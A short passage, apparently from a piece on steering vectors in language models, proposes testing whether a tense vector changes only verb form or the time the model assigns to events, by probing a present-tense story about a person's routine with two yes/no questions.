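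A vector that passes every control in the table might still change only the form of the verb, and not the time the model assigns to the events. To test this, the experimenter could add the vector to the tokens of a present-tense story about a person's routine, then ask in separate runs whether the person still has the routine and whether the person has given it up. If the vector changes the time the model assigns to the events, it should make "yes" less likely for the first question and more likely for the second.
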